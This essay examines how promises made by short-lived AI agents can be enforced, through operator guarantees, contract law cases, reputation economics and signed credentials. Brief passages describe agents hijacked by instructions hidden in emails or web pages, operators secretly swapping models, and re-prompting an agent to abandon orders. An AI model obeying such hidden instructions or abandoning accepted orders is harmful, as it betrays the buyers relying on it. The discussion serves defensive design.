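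If the operator instead tells the agent to ignore old orders, the agent makes no more calls. This breaks no clause, and the Airlock returns the 300 EUR after 30 days.

But the refund might not cover the family's losses. The agent might book three nights for 1,900 EUR, then stop work without sending the passport to the consulate. Every clause would still hold, and the family would get its 300 EUR back, but it would have no visa and might still have to pay for the hotels. If finishing the visa application would cost the agency more than 300 EUR, the agency would save money by abandoning the job.

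The family could reduce this risk by adding a clause that allows only bookings with free cancellation, or one that forbids any booking until the consulate has granted the visa. But with the second clause, suitable rooms might sell out while the family waits.

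## Guarantees by the operator

In the travel contract, the agency could abandon the visa application and lose only its 300 EUR fee. The family would be better protected if the agency had also promised to finish the job itself or pay for the consequences. An operator that makes such a promise guarantees its agent's promises. The seller of the report could do this by telling the buyer, "If our agent doesn't deliver tomorrow, we'll write the report ourselves or refund your 60."

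The argument for relying on a guarantee has three premises:

1. The operator will still exist when the promise falls due, unlike the instance that made it.
2. The operator has money and a good name, and will lose some of one or the other if the promise is broken.
3. The operator controls the agent, so it can make sure that somebody or something writes the report.

If all three hold, the operator's stake in the promise can replace the one the agent lacks.

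### Where the argument can fail

Companies usually outlast a conversation, but a small one can close between taking the money and delivering the report. Its owners can then start again under another name.

A company can also survive and have almost nothing to pay with. Suppose the seller has 1,000 in the bank and its agent has taken 100 prepaid orders. Refunding them all would cost 6,000, so each buyer would get back about 10. If R is the amount a buyer can expect to recover after a default, the buyer breaks even when the chance of delivery is

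(60 − R) / (100 − R)

This is 0.6 with no refund and 0.56 with a refund of 10, so a guarantee from a company with almost no assets barely affects the buyer's decision. It also hardly deters the company from defaulting, because defaulting on all 100 orders saves 4,000 in production costs and the company can lose no more than it has.

A disclaimer can remove the operator's stake. The seller might state on its website that the agent makes mistakes and that nothing it writes binds the company. Consumer law in many countries restricts such terms, but business buyers often have less protection.

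In other cases, the buyer can't find the operator. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on rented servers under an invented name and take payment in cryptocurrency. The developer that trained the model had no part in the sale and probably doesn't know about it.

Finally, the operator may control only part of the job. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations work together, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can address. If the seller's agent gets its data from another company's agent, the seller can promise a refund but can't ensure that the data will arrive.

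### How the law attributes an agent's statements

The law generally gives a seller little room to argue that its agent, and not the company, made a promise. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under the Act, an electronic agent is a tool whose actions count as those of the person using it.

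Under section 14, which Massachusetts enacted as the General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An agent and an individual can also form one, for example when the individual clicks a button knowing that this will complete the purchase. The buyer can therefore have a contract with the seller even if none of the seller's staff saw the order.

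The Act leaves the meaning of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle how long or how good "a report" has to be. It lets an individual undo some of their own errors, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. A seller has no such right for its agent's errors and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. The text, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an official guide, covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that always respond in the same way. Its main rules are:

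- The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's output is.
- Without such an agreement, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- A party can't escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system. The guide applies this to breaches of contract too.

A seller that rents its agent would normally count as the person who "used" the system, even if another company runs it, because the seller put the agent to work and benefits from the sale. Whether the seller can then recover its losses from the company that supplied the agent depends on their contract.

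UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions. Under this rule, a buyer can't rely on something the agent did if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller didn't expect it. For example, if a buyer hid an instruction in a message and the agent responded by promising a free report every day for ten years, the buyer could not hold the seller to that promise.

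Hadfield and Koh describe a wider problem with unexpected actions. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and a principal is normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are hard to identify when an instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million". As an alternative, they discuss making the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. For an episodic agent, this would have the same weakness as a slow bond, because the court would seize the assets long after the episode had ended.

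Lawyers are also drafting standard terms. The European Law Institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft for contracts between companies, which the institute had not yet approved.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

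*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how attribution can work in an everyday dispute. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022, after their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

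Moffatt bought two tickets, flew, and applied for the refund within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay it.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

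Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference between the fares they had paid and the bereavement fares. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total came to $812.02. The two ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 too low.

The case only partly helps the report's buyer, because Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given out false information. When the agent writes "I will deliver tomorrow", it might be describing the seller's plans honestly, so a buyer who never receives the report would more naturally sue for breach of contract.

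The decision also left the question of disclaimers open. Air Canada relied on terms in its published conditions but never showed them to the tribunal, so Rivers treated that defence as unproven. And as a small-claims decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Quoine v. B2C2

When two programs make a contract, the companies running them may not know about it until later. If one company then claims the contract was a mistake, a court has to decide whose knowledge matters. This was a central question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal.

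In April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. As a result, the trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency Ether to two other customers of the exchange at about 10 bitcoins per Ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's software quoted this price because its designer had entered 10 bitcoins as a fallback for when the exchange supplied too few orders. The 13 trades brought B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoins, but Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

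Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Quoine had argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 exploited. The majority replied that both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court had to look at what the programmers knew.

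The test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party making a mistake would accept such an offer, and was trying to profit from that mistake. Knowledge gained between the programming and the contract also counted. A person who discovered the other side's mistake and let the program keep running to exploit it could not use the original programmer's innocence as a defence. The Singapore Court of Appeal found that B2C2 had not tried to exploit a mistake, so the contracts remained valid.

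This reasoning is harder to apply to language models. Suppose the seller's agent offers the report for 6 instead of 60, and the buyer's agent accepts at once. Nobody programmed the buyer's agent to look for misprints, and it might have answered the same messages differently another time. A court could ask what the operator knew when writing the prompt, or what it learned later from the agent's purchases. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

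### What a legal claim is worth

Legal responsibility influences the operator only if disappointed buyers collect what they are owed. As with a bond, the average penalty must be at least the 40 that a default saves, so a refund of 60 deters default only if at least two thirds of buyers collect it. Damages for breach of contract normally aim to give the buyer what performance would have been worth. If that were 100, the damages would deter default as long as at least 40% of buyers collected them.

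Even these shares may be optimistic for small purchases. Moffatt first asked for a refund in November 2022 and got a decision 15 months later. If the report's price were in dollars, the $125 in fees would be about twice what the buyer had paid. A successful claimant may get the fees back, but many people would rather write off 60 than spend a year pursuing it.

### Forms of guarantee

An operator can put its guarantee into a contract in several ways, and they protect the buyer against different things.

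| Form | What the operator agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | That a stated fact is true, such as that its agent has the data for the report | The buyer has to prove that the statement was false |
| Indemnity | To cover specified losses, whoever was at fault | Worth no more than the operator's assets |
| Insurance | To pay a premium so that an insurer covers the loss | Reduces the operator's own loss from a default |
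| Promise not to change the model | To keep the same weights, prompt and tools until a stated date | Hard to verify, and may delay useful repairs |
| Outside audit | To let an independent auditor examine changes | The auditor may find a change too late |

A warranty works best for facts that the seller knows and the buyer can't check. An indemnity is broader. If a late report makes the buyer miss a deadline and lose 500, an indemnity could cover the 500 as well as the price of the report, provided the contract says so.

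Insurance solves the problem of a company with almost no assets, because the insurer has the money to pay. If 10% of orders fail and the insurer pays 60 for each failure, the premium must be at least 6 per order, which reduces the seller's profit from 20 to at most 14. However, a fully insured seller no longer bears the cost of its defaults. Insurers usually respond by excluding deliberate breaches, but then the buyer may have to wait while the insurer and the seller argue about why the agent ignored the order.

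A promise not to change the model deals directly with secret revision. The buyer can verify it only with something like attestation. The promise also needs an exception for urgent security repairs, which the contract could allow if the seller gives notice and offers a refund.

An audit can discourage unannounced changes, but a monthly audit is too slow to protect a buyer whose report is due tomorrow. The auditor needs access to a record of every change and enough independence from the operator to report what it finds.

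### A name that outlasts its owners

Companies also keep many promises that nobody would sue over. In his 1990 essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, the economist David Kreps explained that even people who run a firm only briefly can have a reason to protect its reputation, because they can sell the firm's name when they leave.

Suppose each owner runs the report business for one round, then sells it and retires. A trusted name earns its owner 20 a round from honest sales. Once an owner defaults, customers stop trusting the name and nobody will buy it. If δ is the weight an owner gives to the next round, the price V of a trusted name is one round's profit plus the discounted price the next buyer will pay:

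V = 20 + δV, so V = 20 / (1 − δ)

An owner who defaults saves 40 but loses the sale of the name, which is worth δV, or 20δ/(1 − δ). This equals the value of future trade to a seller who stays in business for good, so the threshold for delivering is again δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.8, the name sells for 100 and the future sale is worth 80 today, so the owner delivers to protect it, even without caring about later customers.

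An AI instance is even more short-lived than these owners, but it doesn't own the name and gets nothing from selling it, so the incentive is the operator's.

Reputation works only if customers learn about defaults and agree on what counts as one. Kreps stressed that contracts can't anticipate every situation, so a firm benefits from a simple principle by which outsiders can judge its conduct. He saw such a principle as part of what a corporate culture provides. Customers can tell more easily whether a firm has kept the promise "We refund every late order" than "We make reasonable efforts to deliver on time".

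Whether an operator meets the threshold also depends on how likely it is to stay in business. An operator that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 if it survives, but has a 30% chance of closing first, has an overall δ of 0.63. That is just below the threshold of 2/3, so its reputation no longer gives it enough reason to deliver.

A larger business has more to lose from cheating one customer. If it has 100 orders a round and a single default would drive every customer away, a δ of about 0.02 is enough to make it deliver. But one change to the prompt can make the agent ignore all 100 orders. The business then saves 4,000 instead of 40, and the threshold goes back up to 2/3, so its size gives it no extra reason not to cheat everyone at once.

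Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that AI agents could trade their records in a similar market. In the example above, someone who pays 100 for a trusted name and defaults on one prepaid order takes in only 60 and loses money. Defaulting on two makes the fraud profitable. Customers would therefore want to know when a name changes hands, and might wait before paying large sums to a new owner.

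### Passing the incentive to the agent

An operator may want to protect its reputation, but the agent that has to write the report gives that reputation no weight. The operator can prompt the agent to deliver the report, or train it with a same-episode reward for delivery.

The operator can also check at six o'clock whether the report exists and, if not, produce it another way, without depending on either method. With δ = 0.8, future trade is worth 80, so the operator would rather spend up to 80 on getting the report written than default. It might lose money on this sale, but it would keep its customers. This protects the buyer whether the agent forgets the order or has no reason to carry it out.

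### When the operator revises its own commitments

The main weakness of an operator's guarantee is that the operator is the one most able to undermine it. The operator can change the agent after the buyer has paid, and may also be able to rewrite the guarantee.

In its terms of use, Quoine stated that a completed order was irreversible, but it also claimed the right to change any of the terms "with or without providing notice". When B2C2 sued over its cancelled trades, Quoine pointed to a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades, which said it might cancel transactions made at abnormal prices. B2C2 waited almost three years for the Singapore Court of Appeal to find that nothing in the documents entitled Quoine to cancel the trades unilaterally.

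A public pledge is easier to withdraw than a contract, because usually nobody has paid for it and nobody can sue. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

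Anthropic presents the new version as a comprehensive rewrite, built around roadmaps for its safety work and reports on risk. Transformer (February 2026), an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Defenders of the policy can argue that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. The objection is that competition is what makes pausing hard, so a pledge that lapses under competition fails when people most need to rely on it.

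Anthropic made this change openly, but that doesn't help people who have already acted on the old pledge and can't reverse what they did. Someone who had joined the company because of the pledge could resign, but could not make the company keep it.

The report's buyer can get better protection by having the guarantee written into the sales contract. The contract can state that the terms in force at payment apply until delivery, and that changing them requires the buyer's consent. The operator could still change its agent's prompt overnight, but it could not cancel the buyer's right to compensation by editing a web page.

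## Identifiers and credentials that tie a promise to a principal

A right to compensation is of little use to a buyer who can't show who owes it. An agent that promises delivery might belong to the company it names, to an impostor, or to a company that never authorised it to sell. Signed digital documents can help the buyer find out which before paying.

### Identifiers, credentials and reliability records

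An identifier distinguishes one agent from others. A credential is a signed statement that others can check about the agent, for example about who authorised it and for what. A reliability record describes how the agent has performed. A seller's agent could have a genuine identifier and a valid credential but a record of delivering only half its reports.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for reliability records. Each record contains a claim that an agent works reliably within stated limits, which cover how much it does without human approval, where it works, what it may do and which controls contain it. The evidence can be the company's own description, its tests, or tests by an independent assessor. The proposal is a working draft, and the next step is to try it on real deployments.

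An identifier can name several things, and they help a buyer in different ways:

| What it names | What the buyer can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Find the conversation that contains the promise | The instance has ended by the time the report is due |
| Model version | Look up tests of the model | Many unrelated sellers may use the same version |
| Deployment | Look up this agent's delivery record | A deployment has no money to pay a refund |
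| Operator or principal | Claim a refund or damages | Which agent made the promise |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) attaches the identifier to an instance, because instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. It treats the link to a person or company as a separate step, called identity binding. Somebody first checks the person's or company's identity, then connects it to the agent or its actions.

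A promise most needs a link to its principal, because only a person or company can be made to pay if it is broken. The buyer also benefits from knowing which deployment made the promise, since its delivery record is relevant, and in which conversation, since that is evidence of what the agent promised. If the seller rents its agent from a software company, the credential should name the seller as principal and the software company as operator.

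### One promise, from delegation to dispute

These documents rely on public-key signatures. The signer has two matching keys, which are long numbers, and signs a document with the private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if somebody changes one character of the document, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key.

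The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for credentials of this kind. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, explain its three roles. An issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps the signed claim, and a verifier checks it. The report sale could use the standard like this:

1. An issuer, such as a bank, checks the seller's company documents and signs a credential stating that a certain public key belongs to the seller.
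2. The seller creates a separate pair of keys for its agent. It signs a delegation stating that the holder of the agent's key may sell reports for up to 60 each until the end of the month.
3. The agent agrees to the sale. The software around the model signs a promise to deliver a named report to this buyer by six o'clock tomorrow, with an order number so that nobody can reuse it for another sale.
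4. The buyer's software checks the signatures on the promise, the delegation and the credential. It confirms that the sale is within the agent's authority and that nothing has expired. It also asks the issuer and the seller's registry whether either document has been revoked.
5. The buyer pays 60 and keeps copies of everything.
6. If the report doesn't arrive, the buyer gives the copies to a marketplace, an insurer or a court, which can repeat the checks and trace the promise to the seller.

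The seller would find it hard to argue that the agent was an impostor or had no authority to sell reports. Chan and colleagues likewise note that identity binding could provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal.

Limits in the delegation help only if the buyer's software can check them. The software can check that a price of 60 is allowed. But if the delegation also limits the agent to 20 orders a day, the buyer can't tell whether an order is the day's twenty-first unless somebody keeps a shared count.

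Revoking the delegation after the sale shouldn't cancel promises the agent has already made. But a dishonest seller could revoke it and then claim that a thief signed the promise later and backdated it. A timestamp from an independent service would show whether the promise was signed before the revocation.

### Signed mandates for payments

If the buyer uses an agent as well, the seller needs to know that the buyer authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates to record this authorisation. In the version Google first published, an intent mandate records what a person allows an agent to buy while the person is away, and a cart mandate records the exact goods and price that the person approved. The merchant also signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil the order.

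If the buyer's agent pays 600 for a report instead of 60, the mandate helps show whether the buyer or the agent made the mistake. The merchant's signature gives the buyer evidence of what the merchant agreed to supply, but it doesn't force the merchant to deliver.

### How far the standards have come

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources and finds no standard that covers an agent's identity from registration to retirement. The most mature standards establish which program is at the other end of a connection. OAuth 2.0, the system behind many "log in with Google" buttons, works well when one user authorises one program. Newer versions of this process name the user and the agent separately, so the agent doesn't appear to be the user.

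In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity for AI agents. One of its five subjects is non-repudiation, which means preventing signers from denying what they signed. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the concept paper gives no guidance on how to build such a system. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

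Companies have introduced parts of the system. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can tell them from an impostor's. The signature identifies the agent's provider but not the customer the agent is acting for, which a buyer would still need to know. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets an operator publish a signed "agent card" describing what its agent can do. The operator writes the card and no outside party has to confirm it, so a signed card can still be inaccurate.

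### Starting again under a new name

A seller that defaults can abandon its agent's identifier, along with the bad record, and return with a new one. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. The attacker could then run hundreds of agents that seem separate and vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

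Customers can discourage this by making newcomers earn their trust. Let F be what a newcomer has to give up before customers will pay it in advance, for example by selling its first reports at a loss. An operator that defaults saves 40 now but has to spend F on a new name in the next round. With δ as the weight the operator gives to the next round, defaulting doesn't pay if

δF ≥ 40

But F also falls on honest newcomers, who won't enter the market if F exceeds the value of all their future sales, which is 20/(1 − δ). So F has to be between 40/δ and 20/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8, any value from 50 to 100 works. At δ = 2/3, only 60 works, and when δ is lower than 2/3, no value of F can both deter cheats and attract honest sellers.

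If a credential names the principal, a company's new agent can inherit the company's record instead of starting with none. But a cheat can also register a new company to escape a bad record, so the issuer has to find out who is behind the company, as a bank does when somebody opens an account. If the issuer checks only an email address, a cheat can still get new names easily.

Some issuers don't check properly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, now TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. An easy-to-get seal is most attractive to sites that can't earn trust in other ways.

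### Shared accounts and sub-agents

Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave each agent its own identity, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys. If ten of the seller's agents share a key, a signed promise can be traced to the seller but not to the agent that made it, and revoking the key would stop all ten. If a software company uses one key for every customer that rents its agent, the signature can be traced to the software company but may not reveal which customer made the sale.

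Sub-agents make the chain longer. The seller's agent might hire another company's agent to collect data, and that agent might hire a third to clean it. Each delegation should allow no more than the one before it, so an agent with permission to spend 20 on data can't give a sub-agent permission to spend 30. This is hard to check automatically because companies describe permissions differently. One company might write "may buy data" in its delegation, and the next might write "may process orders". According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action three or four delegations down the chain.

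The report's buyer can avoid much of this by accepting only promises made under a delegation that the seller signed directly. If a sub-agent then fails to supply the data, the seller still owes the report and has to pursue the sub-agent's operator itself. If the sub-agent makes the promise instead, the buyer is in a weaker position because it has to trace every link in the chain of delegations.

### Stolen keys

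Anyone who steals the agent's private key can sign false promises that pass all the buyer's checks. Copying only the credential is less useful, because the buyer can request a signature on a fresh random number, which requires the key. The operator can store the key in a separate vault that signs on the agent's behalf, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it. The attacker could still use the vault to sign promises, but only while they control the agent.

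Once the operator discovers a theft, it can revoke the key and notify everyone who relies on it. A buyer who paid an hour earlier has still lost 60 unless somebody reimburses them. Short expiry times limit the damage, because a thief can use a one-day key for at most a day. The marketplace's rules should also state who bears losses that occur before revocation. Making the seller bear them would give it a reason to protect its keys.

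### A valid credential on a changed agent

The seller can fine-tune or re-prompt its agent without changing the agent's keys, so old credentials can remain valid for an agent that behaves differently. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator that registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a record of its past behaviour. This could catch an agent that starts to write unusual replies, but an agent that ignores yesterday's order may not look unusual until the deadline has passed.

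Another proposal puts a hash of the model and its software version into the document that defines the agent's identity, so changing either invalidates the identity. As with a published agent, the hash must also cover the prompt, and the buyer still needs attestation.

An outsider can also take over an agent through instructions hidden in an email or web page, and the agent's credential stays valid. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success rates had been falling, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Those figures come from AI developers' tests of models released up to July 2025.

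Issuers can require re-attestation, a new check of the agent after any important change. Hsu and colleagues build a similar rule into their reliability records. In one of their examples, a bank's payments agent has a credential that refers to its record. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the record is invalid until the bank repeats the tests.

This works well for changes that the operator reports or that its systems detect. A seller that means to cheat won't report the change. Even an honest report may come after the buyer has paid.

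### Privacy and anonymous agents

Requiring every agent to carry an identifier could expose the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger personal safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Records of where an agent goes online could also help attackers choose a valuable target and plant malicious instructions on websites the agent often visits.

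A traceable agent doesn't have to display its principal's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only under agreed conditions, such as an unpaid refund. Internet providers do something similar when they identify customers for criminal investigations. The intermediary could still leak the name or give it to people who have no right to it.

Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal only part of it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller's agent could show that a registered company authorised it to sell reports without revealing which company. Otsuka and colleagues caution that even if the proof hides the company's name, records of when and where an agent presents credentials can reveal a great deal about its owner. Investigators need to connect those records after a fraud, but privacy depends on keeping them separate, and no current system fully achieves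 both.

Hiding the seller's identity completely would also prevent it from having a record, because customers couldn't tell whether two sales involved the same seller and so couldn't avoid one that had defaulted. A marketplace could instead give each seller a permanent pseudonym and keep the real name confidential. Customers would see the seller's past deliveries, and the marketplace could identify the seller in a dispute.

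The need for identification also depends on what the agent does. An agent that only reads public web pages makes no promise to anyone. A buyer has good reason to want a seller's name if the seller asks for 60 in advance, but less reason if the 60 stays in escrow until the report arrives. Limiting strict checks to riskier transactions would also help small operators, which may be trustworthy but unable to afford an elaborate identity system.

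### What traceability is worth to the buyer

Suppose buyers can identify only half of the sellers that default, and get their 60 back from 80% of those they identify. The average penalty for defaulting is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24

The average penalty for defaulting is less than the 40 a seller saves by not writing the report. If credentials let buyers identify every seller, the average penalty rises to 48, which is more than the seller saves.

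The operator then has a financial reason to make sure someone writes the report, but its episodic agent still has none. The credential makes the promise traceable and the seller easier to hold liable, but it doesn't make the agent keep the promise.
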